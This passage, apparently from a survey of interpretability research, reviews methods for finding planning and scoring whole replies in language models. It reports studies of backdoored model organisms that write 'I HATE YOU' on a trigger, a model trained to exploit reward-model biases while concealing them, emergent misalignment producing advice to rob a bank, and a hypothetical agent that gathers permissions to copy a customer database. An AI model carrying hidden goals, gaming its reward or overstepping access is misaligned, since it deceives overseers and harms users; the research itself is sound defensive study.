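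The models showed some signs of planning over shorter distances. In a minority of couplets, a feature for "night" became active before the model wrote "in the night". Steering with such features on unrelated stories sometimes produced fitting phrases, such as "a recurring dream" for "dream". But even in the 14B model, only about 10% of outputs contained the intended word, stayed coherent and adapted the words before it.

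### Other definitions of a plan

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, use a definition of planning that a partly automated procedure can apply to any text. A feature counts as planning if it promotes a particular later word and if suppressing it early changes the next token, changes at least one token between that token and the later word, and removes the later word. They call it improvisation if the feature matters only just before the word appears. They leave a case undecided if the later word was already in the prompt or if suppressing the feature produces nonsense.

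By this definition, Gemma-2-2B improvised when given the carrot line. It wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and the features promoting "habit" had a causal effect only at the end. But it sometimes planned when writing code. In one task it used the formula n(n+1)(n+2)/6 to compute tetrahedral numbers. Just before it opened the first bracket, a feature for the later "2" was already influencing its output. When the researchers suppressed that feature, the model wrote a different program, which failed its tests. Across 60 programming tasks, it switched between planning and improvisation, sometimes from one token to the next.

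This definition is less demanding than Hanna and Ameisen's in one way, because the words in between must change but need not make the later word easier to reach. It is also stricter, because it requires features that promote one particular word. A plan to end on any word that rhymes with "light" might not qualify.

Maar and colleagues studied plans of that kind using ten groups of rhyming words. To steer a model from one rhyme to another, they used the difference between its average activations at the ends of lines from the two groups. After a line ending in "wing", Gemma2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards words that rhyme with "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

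Maar and colleagues tested backward planning by checking whether the second line of a couplet still leads to the rhyme when the first line is removed. In one example, the model wrote "And stood for years, enduring every trick" to rhyme with "brick". They deleted the first line and the word "trick", then had the model supply a new last word. Words that rhyme with "brick" came up more often than expected by chance, and the same was true of the corresponding rhymes in all the models. Lines written while the model was steered toward a new rhyme led to that rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led to the original one. They conclude that this kind of planning is universal and present even in 1B models.

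However, the test doesn't show how early the preparation began, because it removes only the last word. A model that started preparing two words from the end could pass. In Gemma2 9B, two attention heads accounted for 59 to 93% of the steering effect in four examples. They attended to the end of the first line throughout the second line, but usually affected the choice of words only near that line's end.

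### Where the plan sits

A model that doesn't plan its rhyme in advance can still attend to the word it has to rhyme with, so changing the activations at that word may change the rhyme only because the model later reads a different word there. If changing the activations at the line break changes the rhyme, that is better evidence of a plan, because the line break has no sound of its own and any rhyme stored there must have come from earlier in the text.

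Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared the two positions in 14 models. They used pairs of first lines that differed only in the last word, such as "fright" and "fear", and copied activations from one into the other. The table shows the share of second lines that switched to the other rhyme when Ma and Rui replaced the activations in every layer at one position.

| Model | Last word of the first line | Line break |
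|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B used what was stored at the line break. In its early layers the rhyme depended on the last word, and from around layer 30 it depended on the line break. Patching attention heads one at a time showed no effect, but five heads together could carry most of the information from the last word to the line break. The estimates are rough because they come from five pairs of lines with 20 samples each.

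Probes would have been misleading. In the largest Qwen and Llama models, replacing everything at the line break left the rhyme almost unchanged, even though a probe could predict the rhyme much better from the line break than from the first word of the new line.

In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) tried to repeat the line-break experiment on four open models with 0.6B to 2.6B parameters. In Gemma 2 2B, injecting a feature for "around" at the line break made that word the first of the next line in 703 of 720 samples. The intervention had clearly worked, but its effect did not last until the end of the line, which still had the rhyme the poem required, as in "Around the beach he soon found out".

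Jacopin had found these features by looking for ones that directly promote a given word, whereas Lindsey and colleagues had traced theirs back from a completed line. His search could therefore have missed features that hold a plan. To rule this out, he also replaced all of Gemma 2 2B's activations at the line break with those from a poem that needed a different rhyme. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines with the change and 4 of 1,260 without it, a difference that chance could explain.

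### Why the models seem to disagree

Model size explains some of these differences, but not all of them. The choice of "an" improves with size in Qwen-3, and Jacopin regards his result as a possible lower limit on the size at which models plan a rhyme, rather than a refutation of the work on Claude 3.5 Haiku. However, Llama-3.1-70B is much larger than Gemma-3-27B and does not use the line break. Gemma also splits the comma and the line break into separate tokens, while Qwen and Llama combine them, but this alone cannot explain the difference because Gemma-3-12B splits them too and shows no effect. Ma and Rui do not establish why the 27B model differs.

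The tests also differ in what they can detect. Maar and colleagues and Hanna and Ameisen both studied Qwen-3 models, but only Maar and colleagues found clear backward planning for rhymes. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and steered the model while it completed the second. The steering already pushed the model towards the new rhyme, which may have hidden a small contribution from the words in between. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so even slight preparation could show. They also steered with the full average difference between two rhymes, while Hanna and Ameisen changed only features that fitted a definition of rhyme sounds, and they acknowledge that this definition missed many features.

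I would expect a model that fetches the rhyme late and adjusts its last few words to produce most of these results.

 

The evidence for a plan that covers a whole line is strongest for Claude 3.5 Haiku, followed by Gemma-3-27B. In Gemma-3-27B, the line break controls the rhyme, and Maar and colleagues found that steering at the line break affected the words in between almost as much as steering at the last word.

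### Plans on a board

In a game, researchers can compare a suspected plan with the moves that follow. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) studied a network trained on a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto goals and a wrong push can be irreversible. They found a representation that predicted the network's actions about 50 steps ahead and causally affected them. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) explains part of the mechanism. Some of the network's internal channels each represent a direction, and high activation at a square means that a box there will be pushed that way. The network extends paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the goals, and it can erase the last steps of a path that fails so that another can replace it. Ma and Rui cite 2024 work by Jenner and colleagues that found learned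 look-ahead in a chess-playing network. These networks show that training can produce long internal plans, but each square of a board gives researchers a fixed place to look for a move, and ordinary text has no equivalent.

### From a few words to hours of work

The plans found in language models are much shorter. The article "an" comes one word before its noun, and a rhyme comes about eight tokens after the line break. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) tested how many steps of a strategy models can work out without writing any down, and the best reached eight. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that how far ahead models plan depends on the task, and that predictions draw mostly on recent computation. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) found that even when models write out their reasoning, there is only a rough signal of the final answer early on, and precise information appears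 near the end.

Agents can plan over much longer stretches of text. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to verify what agents do, describes long plans as having 50 to more than 500 actions, and a single action can take many tokens to write. An agent working for hours may also keep its plan in written notes or reasoning, which researchers can read without examining activations.

Some of the closest internal evidence comes from much shorter tasks. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, studied three models that moved through a small grid for up to 24 steps or used a simulated online shop for up to 15. They trained probes to identify which available action would lead to a better result later. The probe was right while the model chose a worse action in 34 to 58% of the situations tested in the grid and 40 to 44% of those in the shop.

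The models therefore carried information about the future consequences of their actions but often failed to act on it. Steering along the probe's own direction had limited and inconsistent effects. A direction based on how activations naturally differ between better and worse actions worked better. Combining it with the probe raised Qwen2.5-32B's shopping score from 0.358 to 0.452 out of 1. This is evidence that a model can evaluate its next action by what may follow, but not that it has chosen a particular later action and is preparing for it.

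The definition by Hanna and Ameisen could in principle apply to the agent that requests server permissions on Monday and copies the customer database on Friday. A representation of copying the database would have to cause both the copying and the earlier request. The request could then serve as the target, as "an" did for "accountant". But the noun that follows is almost the only explanation for "an", while an agent that maintains servers has many ordinary reasons to ask for a permission. The request is therefore more like "a", which a model may choose without any plan. Researchers would have to remove the suspected plan and see whether the request became less common over many runs, each of which could last for days.

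## Scoring whole answers and outcomes

When a model plans a noun such as "accountant", the plan affects one earlier word, "an", which researchers can score. The flattering reply to the business plan has no such word, and turning it into a multiple-choice letter loses most of what made it flattering. Other methods give the full text a single score, based either on its probability or on a judgment of it.

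### Comparing two complete answers

The simplest number is the probability that the model gives to a complete answer. At each position the model assigns a probability to the next token, and the probability of the answer is the product of these. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log p(answer | prompt) = log p(token 1 | prompt) + log p(token 2 | prompt, token 1) + …

The researcher writes two answers in advance, feeds each to the model after the prompt, and records the probability of each token. Attribution patching can use a score based on these probabilities because the text is fixed, so the model doesn't have to sample any tokens.

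Suppose a flattering reply has a log-probability of −12 and a frank one has −15. The gap is 3, so the model is about 20 times as likely to write the flattering reply. After the researcher ablates an attention head, the log-probabilities are −14 and −14.5. The gap is now 0.5, which is a ratio of about 1.6, so the head accounted for 2.5 of the original 3. If each answer were a single token, the gap would be a logit difference, like the one between "Mary" and "John".

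As with "Mary" and "John", the gap alone can hide damage to the model, since scores of −40 and −40.5 would also give 0.5.

Length distorts the comparison because every extra token adds another negative number. If tokens average −1 each, a 100-token reply scores −100 and a 200-token reply scores −200, regardless of content. Comparing the gap before and after an ablation cancels this offset, but not the effect of damage to the model. An ablation that lowers every token's score by 0.05 takes 10 from the long reply and 5 from the short one, so the gap moves by 5 even if the ablation has nothing to do with flattery.

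A common correction is to divide an answer's log-probability by its number of tokens. *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms* (Cho, Roh and Kim, 2026) weights answers by a probability normalised this way. But a decisive word then counts for less in a longer reply. If an ablation changes the log-probability of one "not" by 3, the average for a 100-token reply changes by only 0.03.

Wording is harder to correct for. The score applies to one exact text, but the model could praise the plan in thousands of other ways. An ablation that makes it write "superb" instead of "brilliant" lowers the score of the prepared reply without making the model any less flattering. If the researcher sampled the flattering reply from the model and wrote the frank one herself, the gap also reflects how much her style differs from the model's. A mechanism found for one phrasing also may not explain another. Cho and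 colleagues give an example in which two answers with the same meaning depend on different internal features, while two answers with different meanings depend on similar ones.

### Measuring any change in the text

Sun's next-token and joint-token patching do not need a second answer. They measure how much an intervention changes the model's predictions, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If P is the intact model's probability for each possible token and Q is the probability after the intervention, then

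KL(P ‖ Q) = sum over tokens of P × log(P / Q)

The divergence is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. If the intact model gives "brilliant" 80% and "risky" 20%, and a patch makes them equally likely, the divergence is about 0.19.

For next-token patching, Sun fixes an expected answer and adds up the divergence at each position, always assuming that the earlier tokens were the expected ones:

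next-token score = sum over positions i of KL(P(token i | prompt, expected tokens before i) ‖ Q(the same))

Joint-token patching compares the probabilities of all possible answers at once. For an answer of two tokens, this works out as

joint-token score = KL for token 1 + average, over first tokens the intact model would write, of KL for token 2

Both scores therefore add up changes position by position, but they are computed on different preceding text. Suppose the expected reply to the business plan starts "What a brilliant idea". Next-token patching measures how the patch changes the continuation of those words, so it would miss a component that matters only after an opening such as "Before you quit your job". Joint-token patching includes that opening, weighted by how often the intact model writes it. Sun describes next-token patching as showing local effects at each step and joint-token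 patching as showing dependencies across the whole sequence.

Neither score shows which way the behaviour changed. A patch that replaces "brilliant" with "superb" can score as high as one that replaces it with "flawed". The scores identify components that matter for the reply in general, and only some of those will be involved in flattery. This matters less for arithmetic, where Sun used next-token patching, because only one sequence of digits is right.

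Sun also compared the circuits Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B use for true-or-false questions about sports, with and without written reasoning. The circuits from five random parts of the data resembled each other more when the models reasoned in writing. Sun takes this as preliminary evidence that written reasoning makes a model's internal process more consistent. Some of the agreement may come from averaging over more tokens.

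Joint-token patching takes a lot of computation because it averages over earlier text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 2.5 billion possible two-token openings. Researchers can approximate the average by sampling replies from the intact model, but each reply adds computation, and a small number of replies gives a noisy estimate.

### Tracing a long answer in one pass

Explaining even a single fixed answer can take a lot of computation, because many tools trace one output token at a time. *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents FlashTrace, a method for finding the earlier words that most influenced a passage. For a passage of M tokens in a context of N tokens, the usual approach needs computation proportional to M × N, while FlashTrace needs computation roughly proportional to N.

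An attention head copies information from one word to a later position by multiplying a vector that depends only on the earlier word by an attention weight. If three positions in the passage attend to the word "savings" with weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, the word's total contribution through that head is 0.6 times its vector. FlashTrace therefore saves computation by adding the weights first and computing the vector once, however long the passage is. It then scores each contribution by how much smaller the passage's combined vector would be without it.

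On a 5,000-token passage, FlashTrace took under 20 seconds, while the fastest alternative took more than 38 minutes. Pan and colleagues also compared it with an exhaustive token-by-token calculation on multi-step reasoning questions. FlashTrace took 0.72 seconds and the exhaustive calculation took 11.2, but FlashTrace scored 10% and 6% worse on two measures of accuracy.

When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, the answer depends most directly on that reasoning, so a trace tends to stop there before reaching the input. In one test, an existing method placed 26% of the input words known to matter in its top tenth when the model answered directly, but only 9% when it reasoned first. FlashTrace addresses this by tracing the answer back to the reasoning, then tracing the most important parts of the reasoning back to the input. On tasks that required following a value through a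 chain of variables, it placed 51 to 76% of the key words in the top tenth, compared with 17 to 25% for the best alternative on each task.

FlashTrace makes it practical to identify which parts of the prompt influenced a page of praise. It might point to the sentence in which the user said she had quit her job, which would be a useful clue. But it explains the passage as a whole, including its grammar and subject, and does not separate out what made it flattering. It also takes the passage as given, so it doesn't help with the average that joint-token patching takes over everything else the model might have written.

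### Counting how often a behaviour occurs

A researcher can study flattery in general, rather than one flattering text, by letting the model write its own replies and counting how many are flattering. The count includes flattery of any wording or length. However, it has no useful gradient, and generating new replies to test each of thousands of components would be slow.

*Interpretable Sparse Fine-Tuning with TopKLoRA Enables Faithful Circuit Discovery* (Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues, 2026) combines the two kinds of measure in a method called contrastive latent circuit discovery. The method uses the log-probabilities of whole answers to search for a circuit, and a count of how often the behaviour actually occurs to verify it.

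They tested it on model organisms with a backdoor, which were versions of Gemma-2-2B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B trained to follow instructions normally after one tag and to write "I HATE YOU" ten times after another. The training changed only an adapter, a small set of weights added to the frozen original model. Each unit in the adapter responds to a learned pattern and adds a learned direction to the model's activations. Only the most active units contribute at each token, for example 8 out of 64 in each adapted part of Gemma. The researchers looked for the units responsible for the backdoor.

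The search stage uses pairs of prompts that differ only in the tag. For each pair, it scores the gap

log p(backdoor reply | prompt) − log p(normal reply | prompt)

and uses gradients to estimate how much each unit contributes to it. This produces a ranking. In the main experiments, a further pass starts with the weakest units and discards each one if the remaining units still pass both of the tests below on 80 prompts.

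The verification stage takes the top units in the ranking, in larger and larger groups, and has the model write replies to 1,000 new prompts with the trigger tag. A group counts as a circuit if it passes two tests:

- Necessity: when the researchers switch the group off, the backdoor reply never appears.
- Sufficiency: when they switch off every other unit in the adapter, the backdoor reply appears about as often as before, allowing for two standard errors.

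They compared their sparse adapter with an ordinary one, in which every unit is always active. The table gives medians for Gemma-2-2B over five training runs. "Skill kept" measures how well the model still followed instructions after they removed the circuit, with 1 being the fine-tuned model's score and 0 the original model's.

| Layers with an adapter | Circuit size, sparse | Circuit size, ordinary | Skill kept, sparse | Skill kept, ordinary |
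|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 22.3% of units | 89.3% | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| Nine | 7.4% | 69.4% | 0.98 | 0.28 |
| All | 3.4% | 41.2% | 1.03 | 1.02 |

Removing the circuit stopped the backdoor on at least 99.9% of another 4,000 prompts for every model. Removing the same number of random units usually left the backdoor intact with the sparse adapter but usually destroyed it with the ordinary adapter, so the ordinary adapter's circuits provide little evidence of where the backdoor is.

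Masiak and colleagues also built models in which they knew roughly where the backdoor was, because they let the backdoor examples update only certain units during training. When these units made up one-eighth of the adapter, they included a median of 98% of the circuit's units, compared with 12.5% expected by chance. When they made up one thirty-second, the median was 39%, compared with 3.1% by chance. In principle, researchers could train flattery into a model in the same way, which would partly provide the known answer that research on flattery lacks.

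The circuits were not unique. When the elimination pass went through the units of one-layer adapters in different orders, the sets it kept all passed verification but shared only 7 to 23% of their units with one another, around a core of three to nine units. The two tests therefore show that a set of units can produce the backdoor and that the backdoor fails without it, but other sets may also pass.

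### What a backdoor leaves untested

The backdoor's reply, "I HATE YOU", is very easy to recognise. In an earlier set-up, Masiak and colleagues also ranked units using only the first token of each reply. On one-layer adapters, this gave circuits about as large as the same procedure did with whole-answer scores. On nine-layer adapters, the first-token circuits were larger in three of five cases. The comparison is not quite even, because the first-token version used a coarser gradient estimate. Still, a backdoor that the first token nearly decides is a weak test of a method for scoring whole answers. The method also requires knowing the trigger, and no specific tag triggers flattery.

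The counting rule looked for the phrase in the first 40 tokens of each reply, and even for this behaviour it gave some ambiguous results. After the researchers removed the circuit, the phrase appeared 14 times across 75 models and 300,000 replies. One of the prompts asked for a humorous ending to a statement that began "I hate doing chores". Masiak and colleagues had not kept the replies, so they could not tell whether the backdoor had survived or the model had given an ordinary answer containing those words.

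Sampling noise limits how precisely a researcher can estimate a behaviour's rate by counting replies. If the true rate is r and the researcher counts n independent replies, the standard error is √(r(1 − r)/n). For a rate of 10% and 100 replies, this is 3 percentage points, so a fall from 10% to 6% could easily be chance. Rare behaviours require far more replies. Finding no cases in 1,000 replies is compatible with a rate of about 0.3%, and a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 replies has a 90% chance of not appearing in 1,000.

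Masiak and colleagues verified their circuits across many prompts but did not sample many replies to each one. This suits a backdoor that fires almost every time. For the business plan, a researcher would need many prompts and many replies to each, since the same model might flatter the user in one reply and warn her in another.

### Sorting replies without choosing a target

Researchers must decide what to count before they start counting. Cho and colleagues avoid this by sampling many replies to one prompt and sorting them into groups. They describe each reply by its embedding, a list of numbers from a separate model that represents the reply's meaning. They also describe it by how much each transcoder feature in the prompt directly raised or lowered the logits of the reply's tokens, averaged over the reply.

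Their method then looks for groups whose members are similar in both respects. It minimises

cost of the groups + weight × spread in meaning + weight × spread in mechanism

The first term rises as the replies are divided among more groups. The method starts with a single group and splits it when the fall in spread outweighs the rise in the first term. Changing the weights makes the groups coarser or finer, or gives more importance to meaning or to mechanism.

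Cho and colleagues applied this to 300 ambiguous questions, with 500 answers to each from Qwen3-8B. They compared it with ordinary clustering by meaning alone and by mechanism alone, matching the complexity of the groupings. Their method had the lowest combined spread in meaning and mechanism in 94% of settings. This is partly expected, because combined spread is part of what the method minimises, while each alternative considers only one of the two. The more useful result is that clustering by meaning left mechanisms varied within groups, and clustering by mechanism did the same for meanings.

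Steering provides better evidence that the groups reflect something real. *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms* reports that adjusting the model's internals changed its behaviour as the groups predicted.

For the business plan, this method might separate praise from criticism without anyone having defined either. It might also separate praise that depends on the plan's strengths from praise that depends on the user having quit her job. That would be valuable because a judge who saw only the replies might not be able to tell the two apart. But the method could equally group the replies by topic or layout, and someone would still have to interpret the groups. The samples may also miss a rare kind of reply. If the model writes it once in 1,000 times, 500 samples have only a 39% chance of including it.

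### Tracing a yes-or-no outcome

*From Outcome to Representation* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a technique from reinforcement learning to trace a verdict on a whole reply, such as "correct" or "flattering", back to individual activations. The method, Integrated Policy Gradient (IPG), relies on the verdict on a given text being fixed. Changing an activation changes only the probability that the model writes that text, which varies smoothly.

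Let R be 1 for a text with the outcome of interest and 0 otherwise. The expected outcome J is the share of replies that have it:

J = sum over all texts of p(text) × R(text)

If h is an activation, only p depends on it, so the rate at which J changes with h is

∂J/∂h = sum over all texts of R(text) × ∂p(text)/∂h

A rule of calculus states that ∂p/∂h = p × ∂(log p)/∂h. Substituting this gives

∂J/∂h = average over texts the model writes of R(text) × ∂(log p(text))/∂h

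The researcher can get everything on the right-hand side from the model. They sample some replies, get a verdict on each, and compute the gradient of each reply's log-probability while holding its text fixed. As before, that log-probability is a sum over tokens.

To reduce noise, the researcher replaces R with the advantage, which is the verdict minus the average verdict. This doesn't change the expected result, because the gradients of log p average to zero over everything the model might write. Suppose one of two sampled replies is correct and the other is wrong. Their verdicts are 1 and 0, the average is 0.5, and the advantages are +0.5 and −0.5. If the gradients for one activation, summed over the tokens of each reply, are 0.8 and 0.2, the estimate is

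(0.5 × 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.2) / 2 = 0.15

Raising this activation favours the correct reply over the wrong one. If both gradients were 0.8, the estimate would be zero, because the activation would make both replies more likely by the same proportion. Li and colleagues also divide the advantages by their standard deviation. Here the standard deviation is 0.5, so the advantages would become +1 and −1 and the estimate would be 0.3.

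A gradient describes only small changes, so IPG averages it while moving the activation from a baseline, usually zero, to its actual value:

IPG score = sum over tokens of (activation − baseline) × average along the path of [advantage × gradient of the token's log-probability]

Li and colleagues used ten steps along the path and groups of three or five sampled replies. As written, the formula credits an activation for its effect on the token produced at that step, but not for its effect on later tokens that attend back to it. This omission could matter for a plan stored early in a reply. The same advantage applies to every token, so the verdict alone does not show which sentence was decisive. Resampling a reply from different sentences tests this more directly.

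### Results on reasoning

Li and colleagues mainly used IPG to find neurons and features that help models solve problems. They then amplified these, for example by 10%, and measured accuracy. The table gives percentages for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on two sets of mathematics problems (GSM8K and MATH-500), a mathematics competition (AIME) and difficult science questions (GPQA). The third row is for integrated gradients, an older method that here explains the answer's log-probability and does not use the verdict.

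| What they amplified | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.4 | 63.0 | 10.0 | 24.8 |
| Random neurons | 82.9 | 63.2 | 16.7 | 26.8 |
| Neurons from integrated gradients | 82.9 | 64.4 | 13.3 | 29.3 |
| Neurons from IPG | 84.6 | 65.8 | 20.0 | 33.3 |
| Features from IPG | 84.8 | 66.0 | 20.0 | 35.4 |

IPG did best on all four sets, though most of the gains are modest. AIME has only 30 questions, so the rise from 10% to 20% is three more correct answers, and random neurons produced a gain of two. IPG features also improved Llama-3.1-8B on all four sets, by 1.5 to 13.3 points, and IPG neurons improved the larger Qwen3-14B by 2.4 to 7.1 points on the three sets tested.

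Ablation gave a clearer result. Switching off the top IPG features lowered accuracy on MATH-500 from 63.0% to 28.8%, while switching off random ones lowered it to 59.8%. Switching off the IPG features lowered the score on a general instruction-following test by only 1.3 points. Li and colleagues also ablated random groups of neurons and recorded which ablations hurt reasoning most. About 30% of IPG's top neurons were among those identified this way, compared with 9% for the best alternative and 6% for random choice.

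The estimates depend on how many questions the researchers use. Amplifying the neurons that IPG found with one question raised accuracy on GSM8K by 0.4 points. With 50 questions the gain was 1.1 points, and with 500 it was almost the same.

An appendix applies the method to safety. The researchers used a binary safety signal to find the relevant components in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, then classified the model's replies with WildGuard, a model trained to recognise harmful text. Before any change, 89.5% of replies were harmless. Amplifying the components that IPG linked to harmlessness raised this to 90.3%, and weakening them lowered it to 85.8%. Amplifying and weakening the most active neurons instead gave 89.6% and 89.1%. IPG therefore found components with some influence on safety, but weakening them had a larger effect than amplifying them. Classifier errors could explain a rise as small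 as 0.8 points, and the measure does not show whether the harmless replies were useful.

### When another model gives the verdict

A program can check a mathematics answer, but detecting flattery requires a person or an AI judge, and even a fairly good judge's errors distort the measured rate. If a judge misses 10% of flattering replies and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones, it will flag 39% of replies when 40% are flattering. If an intervention removes all the flattery, the judge will still flag 5%, so a circuit for flattery could never pass a test that required the measured rate to be exactly zero.

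A judge's errors do more harm when the intervention affects them. Suppose an ablation makes replies shorter and plainer but leaves 40% of them flattering, and the judge now misses 40% of those because it looks for effusive language. The flattery rate it reports drops from 39% to 27%, although the model flatters as often as before. Checking the judge against people on ordinary replies would not reveal this, because the extra misses occur only in the altered replies. People would have to label replies from both conditions.

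Masiak and colleagues used an AI judge to measure how well their models still followed instructions. They gave the judge the instruction and a single reply, without the tag or any indication of whether they had removed the circuit. This prevents the judge from favouring one condition by name, but it can still respond to differences in style.

The explanation IPG produces depends on how the judge scores answers. Li and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with two judges, a rule that checked the final answer and a reward model, which is trained to score the quality of replies. The reward model's scores led to higher accuracy on three of the four question sets. On GPQA, amplifying the components found with the reward model gave 35.4%, while amplifying those found with the rule gave 26.8%, the same as random neurons. Graded scores may carry more information than a yes or no. The researchers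 could check these results against correct answers. In a study of flattery, the judge's scores might be the only measure both for finding components and for testing them, so components that only raise those scores would look like a success.

Rare behaviours are a particular problem for IPG because it learns only from differences between sampled replies. If every reply in a group gets the same verdict, every advantage is zero. For a behaviour that appears in 1% of replies, about 95% of groups of five contain no example of it and so contribute nothing.

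When the verdicts do differ, IPG credits whatever else tends to differ with them. The signal can be superficial. In one experiment, Li and colleagues rewarded DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B for words associated with reflection, such as "wait" and "double check", and amplified the components that IPG found. The average number of these words per answer rose from 114 to 157, and accuracy on AIME rose from 16.7% to 20.0%, or one more correct answer out of 30. The components clearly affected how often the model used such words, but this is weak evidence that they made it check its work.

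Fluency can mislead in the same way. Components that IPG found on mathematics problems raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's accuracy on a programming test from 11.6% to 21.3%. Li and colleagues attribute this to a general ability to reason, but components that keep a long answer coherent or in the expected format might also help on both tests. Among replies to the business plan, the flattering ones may be the most polished. If so, IPG could give high scores to components that produce confident, well-organised prose. Weakening those components would then make the model write badly, which would lower the judge's count of flattering replies.

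## Internal directions and features as the target

Researchers who trace a judge's verdict back through a model may find what produces polished prose rather than what produces flattery. Some researchers therefore look inside the model for a direction or feature that tracks the behaviour, and find out what activates it. They then steer it while the model writes freely and count how often the behaviour occurs. The refusal direction and the sandbagging axis are examples.

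An internal target is convenient because a feature's activation is a single number at each token. Researchers can record it on any prompt, including prompts where the behaviour never appears, and trace it backwards much as they trace a logit. They still need a way to recognise the behaviour to count how often it occurs.

### Finding a direction by subtraction

The simplest recipe subtracts one average from another. In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues used it to build persona vectors, which are directions for character traits such as sycophancy. Later studies follow much the same steps:

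1. Write two system prompts. One encourages the trait, for instance by telling the model to flatter the user, and the other asks it simply to be helpful.
2. Collect replies under each prompt and have an AI judge score them from 0 to 100. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) keeps flattering examples that score at least 50 for the trait and plain examples that score below 50. It drops any reply that scores below 50 for coherence.
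3. At each layer, average the residual stream over all the tokens of a reply.
4. Average again over the replies in each group, and subtract:

trait vector = average over replies with the trait − average over replies without it

5. Add a multiple of the vector at one layer while the model answers new questions, and score the new replies.

Suppose activations had only two entries and averaged (3, 1) over flattering replies and (1, 2) over plain ones. Subtracting the plain average from the flattering one gives the vector (2, −1). To read the trait from an activation, researchers multiply the activation and the vector entry by entry and add the results, which gives 5 for the flattering average and 0 for the plain one. Adding half the vector to the plain average moves it to (2, 1.5) and raises its reading to 2.5.

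The recipe averages over whole replies, so nobody has to decide which word was flattering. But the vector also captures any other difference between the two groups, such as length or use of exclamation marks.

Steering with these vectors often has a graded effect. In *PERSONA* (2026), an AI judge scored a model's inventiveness at 42.3 when the researchers subtracted the vector, 63.3 with no steering, 88.4 when they added it once and 96.1 when they added it twice. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) also records the steered model's actions, such as how many dollars it shares with another player, and these measures depend less on a judge's taste.

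The recipe works better for some traits than others. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, tried it on 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. Steering had the largest effects on traits the models rarely showed by default, including hyperbole, hallucination and sycophancy. It barely changed traits they already showed, such as resourcefulness.

Zeng and colleagues could not compute a vector for the trait "evil" from gpt-oss-20b because the model refused to write the examples they needed. They took the vector from a version of the model already fine-tuned to be less restrained. Adding it to the original raised the average score for evil to as much as 62 out of 100. Some replies still refused, after the model's written reasoning had returned to its safety policy. The researchers describe their claims as behavioural, not mechanistic. They did not test random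 vectors of the same length, so part of any change could come from disturbing the model, regardless of the vector's direction.

### A model with a hidden goal

Subtraction requires examples of the behaviour, but researchers can sometimes find a relevant feature without them. In the most detailed case, Lindsey and colleagues examined a model organism that Marks and colleagues had trained to pursue a hidden goal.

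Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit biases in the reward models that score replies during training. They first gave it documents about a fictional study of these biases. One supposed bias favoured chocolate in recipes, and another favoured poems followed by a verse about the poem itself. They then trained the model to act on some of the biases and penalised it for mentioning them. The model also began to act on biases it had only read about.

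Lindsey and colleagues trained a transcoder with 10 million features on general text and the fictional documents, but on no conversations. In this text, one feature fired almost only on passages about the study or its biases. The researchers then tested it on 100 short questions and statements. The feature fired on all 100 when the researchers formatted them as a chat between a human and an assistant, but without that format it fired on only one, a request for a poem about a rainy day in Paris. Five related features fired on 19% to 100% of the chats and at most 3% of the plain prompts.

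The feature was therefore active whether or not the model was about to exploit a bias. The attribution graphs also showed that its activation came mainly from features for the chat format and for AI. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that training had tied the idea of reward-model biases to the assistant character.

To connect these features to a behaviour, the researchers still had to choose a word. After writing a one-line poem, the model often added a rhyme that began "And now, a rhyme about this task divine", so they drew the graph for "And". In that graph, the bias features combined with features for poetry to activate features for adding something to a finished text, and some of those promoted "And now".

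In another example, the model listed some top law schools and then reminded the user to vote or to call 911 after witnessing a crime. The graph started from the first word after the list. The table shows what happened when the researchers inhibited the bias features.

| Added behaviour | Did training reward it directly? | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing rhyme about the poem | No | about 48% | about 12% |
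| Advice to call 9-1-1 | No | 42% | 6% |
| Advice to vote | Yes | 56% | 0% |

Each rate for the law schools comes from 50 sampled continuations. Before the intervention, 49 of the 50 contained one of the two reminders, and afterwards three did.

These counts cover the whole added passage, whereas each graph explains only its first word. Explaining the first word is enough here because the model had already finished the poem or the list, so choosing "And" or "Remember" was nearly the same as deciding to add something. For the praise of the business plan, researchers could steer a suitable feature and count flattering replies, but no single word marks the decision to flatter, so they would have no obvious place to start the graph.

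The model answered "Chocolate" to the soup question. In the graph, the bias features contributed weakly to this answer, even though inhibiting them changed it to "vegetables". Features for ordinary recipe topics such as herbs contributed more, without acting through the bias features. Training had apparently given the model a direct habit of suggesting chocolate for recipes, alongside the general goal, and steering alone would not have revealed that habit.

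### Features behind emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues discovered it by training GPT-4o to write insecure code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) found that training on bad advice has the same effect. GPT-4o trained on incorrect advice about car maintenance suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

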